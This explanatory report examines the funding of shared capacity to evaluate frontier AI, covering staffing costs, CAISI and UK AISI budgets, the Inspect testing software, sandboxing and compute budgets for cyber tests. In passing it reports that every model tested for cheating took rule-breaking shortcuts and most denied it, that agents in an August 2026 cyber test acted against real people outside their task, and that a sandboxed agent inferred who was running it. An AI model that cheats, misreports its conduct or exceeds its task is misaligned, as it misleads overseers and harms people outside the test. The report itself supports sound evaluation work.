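# Funding Shared Capacity to Evaluate Frontier AI: Staff, Tools, Legal Review, Emergency Readiness and Independence

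## What is shared evaluation capacity, and who provides it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do despite its safeguards.

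Developers evaluate their own models and usually publish some of the results in a system card, a report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Organisations that test models they did not develop are called third-party evaluators, and those that belong to a government are called public evaluators. According to Brundage and colleagues, at the end of 2025 most third-party evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and developers took part by choice.

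### One test, from question to report

In April 2026 the UK's public evaluator, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic, could attack a company's network from start to finish without human help. The institute already had a stock of "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model must find a string of text hidden in a target computer, and Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level ones. But each of those tasks tests a skill in isolation, while a real intrusion chains dozens of steps across many machines.

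To test longer attacks, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had built a cyber range, a simulated network for practising them. The range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that staff gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, and let it use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) in each of ten attempts. The model took over the whole network in three attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. Counting steps lets evaluators track a model's progress towards a full attack before it completes one.

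The test showed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. The range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. However, its performance was still rising when it ran out of tokens, so three in ten probably understates what it could do on that range with a larger token budget. The result also applies to only one version of the model. When the AI Security Institute tested a later version, it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, which the earlier version had failed to finish, in three of ten.

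Staff do much of the work in such a test before the model arrives. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, describes how the institute ran tests in its first year. Staff designed the tasks, measured how humans or older models did on them, and drafted the report, including its headline claims, before they worked with the new model. They then tried to get the model to show its full ability, a step called elicitation, by using better prompts, extra software tools, further training and ways around its safeguards. They did this on a separate set of tasks, because tuning a model on the scored tasks would inflate its score. Human experts marked the answers, or a second model marked them from a rubric after staff had checked its marks against those of experts.

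Tests become outdated quickly. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a much harder range, with stronger security controls and no planted way in. Both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre then told organisations to reassess their resilience.

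### Ability, behaviour and safeguards

Both ranges test what models are able to do. UK AISI ran Zero Energy on versions of the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so a perfect score there does not show what a member of the public could get the model to do.

Tests of behaviour look at what a model does when it has a choice. In 2026 UK AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* explains that every task had clear rules and an intended route to the solution, so evaluators could spot a model that took a shortcut or broke the rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five did this and that most would not admit it when asked. A model that cheats can also earn a score it does not deserve on ability tests.

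In a safeguard test, the evaluator tries to get a forbidden answer from a model with its protections on. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber "jailbreak" tests (attempts to talk a model past its rules), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but Astra still did not refuse about one in twelve requests in a set that OpenAI chose, and a determined attacker can try many times.

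Evaluators have several methods, which differ greatly in cost. Automated question sets are cheap and cover many subjects. Agent tasks, such as the cyber ranges, give the model tools and a goal. In red teaming, human experts probe the model for weaknesses. An uplift study compares people who use the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search; NIST, the US standards agency, published draft guidance on such studies in November 2026. In its early scheme, the AI Security Institute began with automated tests, which took one to two weeks including checks and reporting, and moved to slower methods if the results looked worrying. Full red teaming and uplift studies could take several weeks. The institute said that how far cheap tests can substitute for expensive ones was an open question.

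### The case for sharing, and the case against

Shared evaluation capacity is the staff, tools, computing power, agreements and legal expertise that serve many users of test results instead of one developer. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) calls evaluation a "shared measurement infrastructure" that developers use to judge themselves, customers use to make choices, funders use to allocate money and regulators use to decide when to intervene.

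The economic argument for sharing evaluation capacity rests on fixed costs. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the quickest attack on the Zero Energy range took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The range came out of months of work on harder tests, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. Once a range exists, testing one more model on it is cheap by comparison, and letting one more person read the result costs almost nothing. If every bank, hospital and ministry built its own range, each would pay that fixed cost to learn the same thing.

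Yet each of them would prefer that somebody else paid. If a test costs a fixed sum *F*, and *n* organisations would each gain *v* from knowing the result, the test is worth having when *n* × *v* is greater than *F*. But no organisation will buy it alone unless *v* is greater than *F*. In a hypothetical case where the test costs £2 million and 50 organisations would each gain £100,000, the result is worth £5 million to the group, but nobody orders the test because it costs far more than any one of them would gain. Economists call such a result a public good, because one user can benefit from it without leaving less for others, and it is hard to exclude people who do not pay.

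An evaluator could recover some of its costs by selling its results only to subscribers, but a hospital that never subscribed is just as exposed to an AI-run intrusion as one that did. Developers also have a free-rider problem. Brundage and colleagues point out that if only some companies submit to outside scrutiny, the responsible ones bear its costs while the public stays exposed to risks from the others.

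There is a good case for sharing evaluation capacity, but a weaker one for having only one evaluator, because everyone who relies on that evaluator inherits its mistakes. In a small example from Zero Energy, Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. That error is public, so readers can allow for it. If nobody noticed an error, the government, the press and every company that acted on the result would be wrong in the same way.

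A second team's results can also call an earlier finding into question. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026 by the commercial evaluator Irregular, found that the model posed a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. In December, UK AISI reported that the same model had beaten a hardened network in every completed run. The two findings may be compatible, since the targets were different and "hardened" covers a wide range of defences, but someone who had read only one of them would have been too sure of how the model performs against hardened targets.

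A second or third evaluator adds more when it works independently of the others. If three teams each have a one in ten chance of missing a danger, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is one in a thousand. If all three run the same faulty task, that chance stays close to one in ten. Shared software such as Inspect, UK AISI's free testing framework, saves every team work, but a bug in it can affect all of their results.

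Brundage and colleagues add a political objection. They want private auditors to do most of the auditing under public oversight, partly because most governments struggle to keep enough experts and partly to avoid concentrating power over AI oversight in one institution. Several of them work for organisations that would do this auditing, so the proposal should be read with some care, though the worry about concentrated power does not depend on who raises it. A sensible reading of both cases is that evaluators should share expensive inputs, such as ranges, computing power and secure facilities, while at least two teams choose their own tasks and draw their own conclusions.

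### Who tests, and who acts on the results

**UK AISI** is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has tested frontier models since November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The AI Security Institute describes its access to leading models before release and to some of what developers know about them. UK AISI can choose its tests, publish, advise ministers and award grants, but it cannot order a developer to hand over a model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the two companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them.

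**CAISSI**, the American counterpart, is part of NIST in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence since autumn 2026. The latest name follows the federal government's switch from the term "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" (Terrill, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, 2026). Its tasks include voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessments of foreign models (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow it to test models before and after release (CDO Magazine, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands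 Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

**The EU AI Office**, part of the European Commission, has legal powers under the EU AI Act. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them under standardised protocols. The Office supervises that duty, and can request documents and evaluate a model itself.

Non-profit evaluators include METR, which reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Commercial evaluators, such as Irregular, do similar work. Both see what a developer agrees to show them, and contracts often limit what they may publish. Some proposals would have governments license or designate private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check AI systems against set requirements.

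**Developers' own teams** see the most, and their employers decide whether to release a model. OpenAI runs an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended and can block its use even inside the company. OpenAI also sets its own danger thresholds. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level for a model that can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help.

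**Funders** are the governments, foundations, investors and companies that pay for this work. They rarely see more than published results, but they decide which evaluators grow.

Dave and colleagues map these relations among six types of actor. The table follows their map, except that the evaluators' level of access comes from Brundage and colleagues.

| Actor | What it sees | What it can decide |
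|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Internal tests, user data and sales, plus everything public | How to train a model and when to release it |
| Evaluators | Models, as deeply as developers allow | Which tests to build, publish and retire |
| Customers | Published scores, news, their own experience | Which model to adopt |
| Regulators | Public scores, technical reports, audits, incidents | Whether to require tests or disclosure |
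| Funders | Scores, market adoption, media mood, past incidents | Where money goes |
| Media | Scores, market shifts, incidents, regulators' actions | What to cover |

Real organisations can belong in more than one row. A developer also evaluates its own product, and the EU AI Office can both test and regulate. A gap in the map matters more for the question of funding. In the simulation that Dave and colleagues build on it, funders invest in developers, and invest more in those with high scores. This leaves out the money that pays for testing, which is separate and carries different incentives.

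### Three needs and a funding problem

A shared evaluator needs staff who can build tests, push a model to its limits and recognise a dangerous answer. It also needs tools (software, computing power and access to models), and these must be secure. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in a cyber test had acted against real people outside their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and could resume most evaluation work only around the start of October, after tightening its controls, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

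It also needs legal review to check that a test may lawfully go ahead and that its result can support a legal decision. Testers may want a safe harbour, which is a promise or law that protects people who test in good faith from lawsuits, prosecution or loss of access. All three needs grow at once in an emergency, so there is reason to hold surge capacity, meaning people, computing power and agreements ready for a sudden rise in demand.

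Every likely funder of shared evaluation capacity has an interest in the findings. Developers want to release their models, governments want to promote their industries and watch their rivals, and foundations have views about which dangers deserve attention. Capture occurs when an evaluator's choices or findings serve whoever funds it, hosts it or gives it access. The free-rider problem makes capture more likely, because when most beneficiaries pay nothing, the evaluator depends on the few who do.

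## What staff does a public evaluator need, and what do they cost?

Most of a public evaluator's budget goes to staff, who must come from several professions. The table lists the main roles and what usually happens when one is left unfilled.

| Role | Main work | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineers | Build tasks, practice networks and the software that runs them | Faulty tasks, so nobody knows whether the model or the test failed |
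| Elicitation specialists | Find the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's full ability | Scores are too low, and a dangerous model looks safe |
| Biology and chemistry experts | Choose the steps that matter in making a weapon, and mark answers | Tests measure textbook knowledge instead of practical help |
| Cyber experts | Design realistic targets and read the attack logs | Success in the test says little about real networks |
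| Statisticians | Decide how many attempts to run and how sure to be of the result | Luck passes for a real difference |
| Security staff | Protect models and findings, and contain AI agents | A leak or an escape, after which testing stops |
| Lawyers | Clear the tests and negotiate access to models | Unlawful tests, or no model to test |
| Operations staff | Hire, buy equipment and brief officials | Scientists do this work, and results arrive late |

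Weak elicitation is probably the worst of these gaps because it is hard to notice. The report records a low score, and only a better-staffed team would discover that the model would have passed with another prompt or tool. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that evaluators also have to read through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning. They need to know whether the model reached an answer by trying everything, or failed because the question was faulty.

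Small tests need a statistician's eye too. Claude Mythos Preview took over UK AISI's practice network in three of ten attempts, and a later version did so in six of ten, which looks like a doubling. But with only ten attempts each, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 60% for the earlier version and from 31% to 83% for the later one. On that network alone, the difference could be luck. (The later version also finished a second network that had defeated the earlier one, so real improvement is still the better guess.)

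An actual hiring plan covers fewer kinds of roles than the table. NIST asked for 34 new posts at CAISI, the US centre, in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. They include five AI research scientists, five AI evaluation scientists, two specialists in offensive cyber work and two data scientists. None is titled biologist, lawyer or security officer. CAISI can presumably borrow such people from elsewhere in NIST and from other agencies, but in an emergency their own departments will want them too.

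### Which work should stay inside government

A government does not have to employ everyone who builds its tests. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, describes four arrangements: a public evaluator can build a test alone, build it with contractors, give grants to outside groups, or leave the job to AI companies. The paper announces nine criteria for choosing among these but numbers only eight.

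Four of the criteria concern the risk: how rare the expertise is, whether the work needs classified information, how urgent the test is, and whether the people building it have good reason to want the danger prevented. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it requires, what it costs to develop, how much technical skill it takes, and how easily others could check that the finished test works.

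The decision then starts with who has the skills, clearances, access and money to build the test. The choice among those candidates depends on who would be fastest and who is independent enough for the danger in question. A company with a conflict of interest might still be acceptable if a public body could quickly spot a bad test.

Thurnherr and colleagues argue that government should build in-house a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, because the test may need classified information and deep access to the model. A study of whether a model helps people use public biological knowledge for the same purpose needs neither, so they would have public bodies fund several outside groups, and perhaps require companies to build tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for cyber misuse, assuming that testers use the model's ordinary interface.

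That last answer is already out of date. UK AISI's hardest cyber test of 2026 used models with their safeguards disabled and drew on advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. Under the paper's own criteria, the extra access and sensitivity make government better suited to run that kind of test. Some of the paper's contributors also work for outside evaluators that could receive the grants, so the cases where the paper favours grants deserve a close look.

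The criteria cover how to build tests, but not who should run them and judge the results. The paper cites a study of nine auditing regimes in other industries, in which public bodies, or private bodies they appointed, played a larger role where risks were high and information was sensitive. Too much public involvement could make the regime less efficient. Government could reasonably keep classified work, the choice of what to test and the final interpretation of results, and contract out much of the question-writing, software and studies with human participants. It would still need enough experts of its own to judge the contractors' work.

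### The $84 million estimate

IFP published the most detailed public estimate of what such a centre costs, as part of an argument for a larger CAISI budget. After talking to people at leading evaluation organisations, it estimated the staff needed for each task that the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan gives to CAISI. A "limited" centre, with basic tests and baseline standards, would cost $26 million a year, and an "equipped" one that could do all of those tasks would cost $84 million.

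IFP estimates that each staff member costs about $351,000 per year. This is a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs. The table rebuilds the larger budget from IFP's stated rates.

| Item | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | 3.5 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | 24.6 |
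| Monitor AI progress and run evaluations | 13.7 |
| Share findings, shape standards, work with industry | 10.2 |
| Subtotal, about 148 people | 52.0 |
| Support staff, one for every 6 to 10 technical staff | 5.2 to 8.7 |
| Other overhead, 10% of staff costs | 5.7 to 6.1 |
| Contracts and grants, 10% of staff costs plus overhead | 6.3 to 6.7 |
| Computing, 8% of the same base | 5.0 to 5.3 |
| Total | 74.2 to 78.7 |

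The stated rates therefore give a total $5 million to $10 million below IFP's headline figure of "up to" $84 million. To reach $84 million with the same percentages, the centre would need about 184 people, with one leader or support worker for every four technical staff. The difference is too small to change the argument, but $75 million to $84 million describes the estimate more fairly than $84 million alone.

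By the same arithmetic, the $15 million CAISI had in 2026 would pay for 43 people if all of it went on staff. If CAISI spent the same shares of its budget on overhead, contracts and computing as in IFP's model, it would have about $1 million for computing and 33 people, compared with 57 at the limited centre.

### Which assumptions matter

Every line in the model is a multiple of headcount and salary, so a 10% error in either changes the total by about $8 million. The assumed salary could be too high or too low. NIST budgeted $143,913 or $169,279 for each of its new technical posts, well below IFP's figure. But to compete with AI companies, the evaluator might pay a quarter of its 184 staff twice IFP's salary, which would add $9 million in salaries alone.

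IFP may also have counted some overhead twice. It based the 1.8 multiplier on NIST's ratio of internal operating costs to salaries, which should already include much of what the extra 10% is for. Without that 10%, the $84 million becomes about $76 million.

Still, NIST's plan costs about as much per person as IFP's model. Its requested increase of $16.1 million for 34 posts comes to $472,000 per post, compared with IFP's figure of about $456,000 per person, but the money is divided differently. Salaries and benefits make up only a third of NIST's increase, partly because NIST expects to fill the posts gradually, and much of the rest goes to research contracts, outside services and equipment.

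Computing affects the total less than headcount does. At 8%, the equipped centre would have about $5.7 million a year for computing. Tripling that share to 24% would add $11 million, which is less than the effect of a 15% error in headcount. Whether 8% is enough depends on the tests. At about $50 each, the price of the fastest attack on UK AISI's hardest network, $5.7 million would pay for more than 100,000 runs. Longer attempts, further training of models and large numbers of repeats cost far more. The extra computing can also change a test's result, so an evaluator that cannot afford these methods will tend to underestimate what models can do.

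IFP's weakest assumption is that evaluation suites can run for many years before they need major updates, which would let engineers finish the first wave and move on to running tests. The cyber results of 2026 suggest that tests become outdated much sooner, since models went from first completing UK AISI's 32-step attack to reliably beating a much harder network in about eight months. If tests become outdated that quickly, the $24.6 million for developing them is a permanent cost, and the engineers are never free for other work.

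### How the UK compares

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. At roughly $1.30 to the pound, its budget is about $86 million, almost exactly what IFP wants for CAISI. This match gives IFP's estimate less support than an independent comparison would, because IFP checked its staffing levels against UK AISI's. The budgets also cover different things. UK AISI has priority access to national computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, so its £66 million may not include the full cost of the computing it uses. It can also mobilise over £15 million in research grants.

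IFP calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the UK's spending as a share of total government budget. That comparison is not much use, because the cost of testing a model does not rise with the size of the country that tests it. The US could run the same cyber range as the UK for about the same money.

### Why the US budget is $10 million or $15 million

Both figures are right for fiscal 2026, the US budget year that ended in September 2026. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI. The centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to federal government technology. The loan was spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, so adding half of it to the appropriation gives $15 million.

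Comparisons with the UK differ because they use different figures for the US centre's funding. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, used $15 million, and put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, used $10 million, and put the budget of the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, at about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's. The lower figure is the better guide now, because the loan covered only the two earlier years. At IFP's rates, $10 million pays for about 22 people.

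For fiscal 2027, the president asked Congress for $27 million, made up of an $11 million base and the $16 million increase. *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), gave the total as $28 million. NIST said the increase would let it publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four. The request is close to the cost of IFP's limited centre, and IFP notes that officials prepared the request before the release of Mythos Preview.

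Congress had not agreed on a full-year figure by early December 2026. The government was running on a stopgap law that lasted until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Such laws generally hold agencies to the previous year's spending, which makes it hard to start hiring for 34 new posts.

The committee bills give little assurance of funding for CAISI. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would give NIST $1.3 billion, 29.6% less than in 2026, and its summary has no separate line for CAISI. The Senate committee's version, released in November, backs AI research at NIST in general terms. IFP suggests that NIST could move money to CAISI from its other laboratories, but Gates and Szakal show that the House bill would cut the laboratories' funding from $844 million to $725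 million.

Two larger figures, $20 million and $100 million, are authorisations, which permit Congress to spend money later but provide none. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient", offered an amendment for $100 million, and withdrew it. He said nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer attributed the $20 million to a House rule against exceeding the appropriations committee's ceiling, which was $20 million at the time. The $100 million also appears in a draft of the broader Great American AI Act, which its sponsors had not introduced by July. Neither authorisation had become law when Transformer published its article,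 and the $20 million would be less than the president's request.

### Pay, hiring and keeping people

A larger budget alone would not solve the pay problem, because pay for most government workers is capped. New PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the cap, and senior researchers five times or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' proposal *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. Some researchers also own shares in AI companies, which complicates government employment. In September 2026 President Trump formalised a plan to freeze most federal pay from January (Heckman 2026, *Shutdown threat lifted as House passes stopgap spending bill*).

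IFP points to two ways around the cap: special pay authorities for senior scientists and hiring outside the normal civil service process. The House bill would limit how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment to remove that limit too.

Hiring is slow even after funding arrives. NIST expects its 34 new posts to provide only 25 full-time workers' worth of labour in their first year, equivalent to each post being empty for about three months.

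Security clearances further limit whom an evaluator can hire. Thurnherr and colleagues write that large-scale development with classified material is difficult in the private sector, and impossible for the most sensitive material in some areas. But they warn against exaggerating the need, since many biology tests involve only ordinary laboratory advice and troubleshooting. A sensible evaluator would seek clearances only for the few staff who handle classified material, so that the others could start work without waiting.

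Secondment is faster. Existing rules let CAISSI borrow staff from universities, non-profits and other agencies, sometimes while their home agency keeps paying them. IFP calls such measures piecemeal and thinks they would not be enough even for the limited centre. Borrowed experts also take what they have learned with them when they leave, and those paid by outside groups may be less independent.

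FAS proposes a bigger change, in which the government would fund a laboratory run by a contractor and exempt from federal pay scales. A small version might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Recent laboratories of this kind took 12 to 18 months to set up, and the sponsoring department must show that it has the expertise to judge the laboratory's work. The plan would therefore add to CAISSI's staff needs at first, and it would not help a government that needs testers within months.

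Some researchers will accept lower pay for interesting work. FAS notes that many top researchers in industry have been looking for university posts, which pay far less, because they want more research freedom. UK AISI, which describes itself as a startup in the government, has recruited leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and can offer long-term funding commitments. The American centre has a harder case to make to recruits because it has one-year budgets and lost two directors in 2026. Transformer also reported that the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June. By November, ABC News was reporting staff departures.

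## What software, computing power and model access does it need?

Besides staff, an evaluator needs infrastructure to run its tests. UK AISI says that much of this infrastructure is invisible and rarely documented, and that every team attempting serious evaluation builds it from scratch. In June 2026 it released an Engineering Playbook to spare other teams that work, with links to open-source code where it exists.

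The Playbook divides the system into five layers. Evaluate is the program that runs the tests, and Isolate is the containment around them. Connect sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, so the evaluator can audit the calls and control their cost. Run is the platform researchers work on, along with its data and machines. Scale provides supercomputers for hosting the largest open-weight models, which anyone can download.

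### From a task to a score

Many test tasks are free. Inspect Evals, a public collection, has more than 200 ready-made evaluations in subjects such as coding and reasoning. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* credits two outside groups, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, with helping UK AISI build it. But developers can download public tasks too, and a model trained on the answers will score too well. An evaluator also needs private tasks for this reason.

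UK AISI tests models with Inspect, software it made freely available in May 2024. For each task, Inspect sends the model instructions and a list of tools. When the model calls a tool, for instance to run a command, Inspect passes on the call and returns the result. This continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. Inspect then scores the answer and logs the run. Apollo Research, another evaluator, tried Inspect for three months and then dropped its own software, because Inspect already had features that Apollo would have needed months to develop.

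The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the model can reach. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in, which keeps the model away from the program testing it. Evaluators can use Docker for simple tests, Kubernetes for more complex environments, or Proxmox, which runs separate virtual machines, for the riskiest work. They decide separately how far to restrict the model's tools, its access to the host computer and its network access.

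These choices had consequences in the August 2026 incident, when agents acted against real people. The AI Security Institute had used virtual machines to separate the agents from its other systems. But it had left internet access on, because a human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. This separation did not protect people on the internet. Cutting the connection would have made the test safer but less realistic, a trade-off that better software does not remove.

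Sandboxes can leak information as well. In an experiment UK AISI described in April 2026, an agent inside one worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of a human operator and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Scoring is easy when a program can check the answer, such as a hidden string or code that must pass its tests, but the score can still mislead. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 records of test runs and found refusals and faulty tools, either of which can make a capable model look weak. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, and AISI found it in all of its cyber evaluations.

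Nobody can read all those transcripts themselves. CAISI built a system on top of Inspect that uses language models to search transcripts for cheating. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* is a free tool for similar work, and it lets users check its detectors against human-labelled examples. Evaluators should run this check, because an unreliable detector would introduce errors of its own.

The logs need secure storage because they can contain private tasks, the output of unreleased models and, in a biology test, advice that would help an attacker. In July 2026, UK AISI's engineers described using frontier models to search their research platform for configuration mistakes.

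### What open tools cost after release

Inspect is free to download, but somebody has to maintain it as developers change the interfaces to their models, new agents need new tools, and users find bugs and security holes. AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), released two years after the first public version, is still labelled "beta". Judging by its version number, there have probably been more than 200 small releases, or about two a week.

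Outsiders do some of the work on Inspect. More than 240 people have contributed to its main code, and UK AISI lists extensions by groups such as Meridian Labs, Transluce and Arcadia. Somebody still has to review these contributions, and an outside group can lose interest or funding. UK AISI gave no maintenance budget when it announced the Playbook. At IFP's rate of $351,000 per staff member, a hypothetical team of five would cost about $1.8 million a year. That is little for a tool that several governments and companies rely on, but funders can easily forget it because grants tend to pay for new things. Shared use also raises the question of which country controls the platform.

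### How much computing is enough

Every test of an agent limits how long the agent may work, usually in tokens. In July 2026 UK AISI warned that common limits can make models look less capable, and so less dangerous, than they are. Its briefing, *More compute, more capability*, draws on a paper by its Science of Evaluation team.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model had ten attempts at each task, five with software feedback on whether each answer was right and five without. The models could use 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, summarise their earlier work when they ran short of room, and submit up to 999 answers. The researchers added existing results from two cyber tests: 71 capture-the-flag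 tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step network attack, with up to 100 million. The combined data covered 12 models.

The cyber results changed most. UK AISI measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. Models solved around 8% of the capture-the-flag tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens, and no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

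A fixed token limit affects long tasks most. UK AISI estimates that agents need thousands of tokens for work that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens, so a low limit understates progress between generations. Among models released over the previous year, the time horizon grew about 60% faster when UK AISI measured it with the larger token budget. A doubling that appeared to take eight months with the smaller budget would take five with the larger one.

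Outside cyber, the results were mixed. Going from the usual budget to the largest one added about 12 percentage points on both Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, and FrontierMath, though the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 tasks and varied widely between models. The gain was 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software test, and practically nothing on a medical test. The briefing gives a much larger gain for software, about 25%, because it starts from 1 million tokens, while evaluators already tend to use far more on SWE-Bench Pro, up to about 16 million. The warning is therefore well supported for cyber tests but weaker as a general rule. METR (2026) similarly says that a raw score is fine where extra spending barely changes it, but that a measure has to account for spending where the returns are high.

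The design counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right, which makes the models look better than they might in ordinary use. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether it was right, but only 9 when it did not. A researcher with an open question gets no such feedback, but an attacker often does because an intrusion either works or fails. The method therefore suits cyber tests better than most others.

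Additional tokens also bring diminishing returns. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. UK AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might score 30% with 50 million, which is about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. UK AISI therefore looks for a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more computing no longer brings new tasks within a model's reach.

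### A worked example

The cost of running a test is the number of tasks, times the attempts per task, times the cost per attempt. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full cyber evaluation with 107 tasks, five attempts at each and a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt. In UK AISI's March tests, attempts with that budget cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The table combines these figures and then enlarges the test one step at a time. Doubling the token budget doubles the cost in the table, which is probably an overestimate because many attempts end early.

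| Test | Attempts | Most tokens it could use | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 tasks, 5 attempts each, 50 million tokens | 535 | 27 billion | $5,350 |
| 20 attempts each | 2,140 | 107 billion | $21,400 |
| 20 attempts each, 100 million tokens | 2,140 | 214 billion | $42,800 |
| The same, for three versions of the model | 6,420 | 642 billion | $128,400 |

Each of these changes is reasonable, but together they multiply the cost by 24. IFP's model would give a fully equipped US centre about $5.7 million a year for computing, enough for 44 of the largest tests. The roughly $1 million that CAISI could have spent on computing in 2026 would pay for seven. The cost also depends on the price of each attempt. At $50, which is what the fastest attack on the Zero Energy range cost, even the smallest test comes to $26,750. An evaluator that relies on a developer's free credits lets that developer influence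 how large the test can be.

Testers make the extra attempts to catch rare successes. If a model completes a dangerous task one time in ten, five attempts will all fail 59% of the time (0.9^5). With 20 attempts, the chance that they all fail drops to 12%. If the model succeeds one time in a hundred, a tester needs 299 attempts to be 95% sure of seeing at least one success. At $10 per attempt, that costs about $3,000 for a single task.

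Costs multiply in the same way for other kinds of test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine sets of tasks. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. Spending more did not always improve results. On one set of web tasks, an agent that cost $171 to run scored 42%, while one that cost $1,577 scored 40%.

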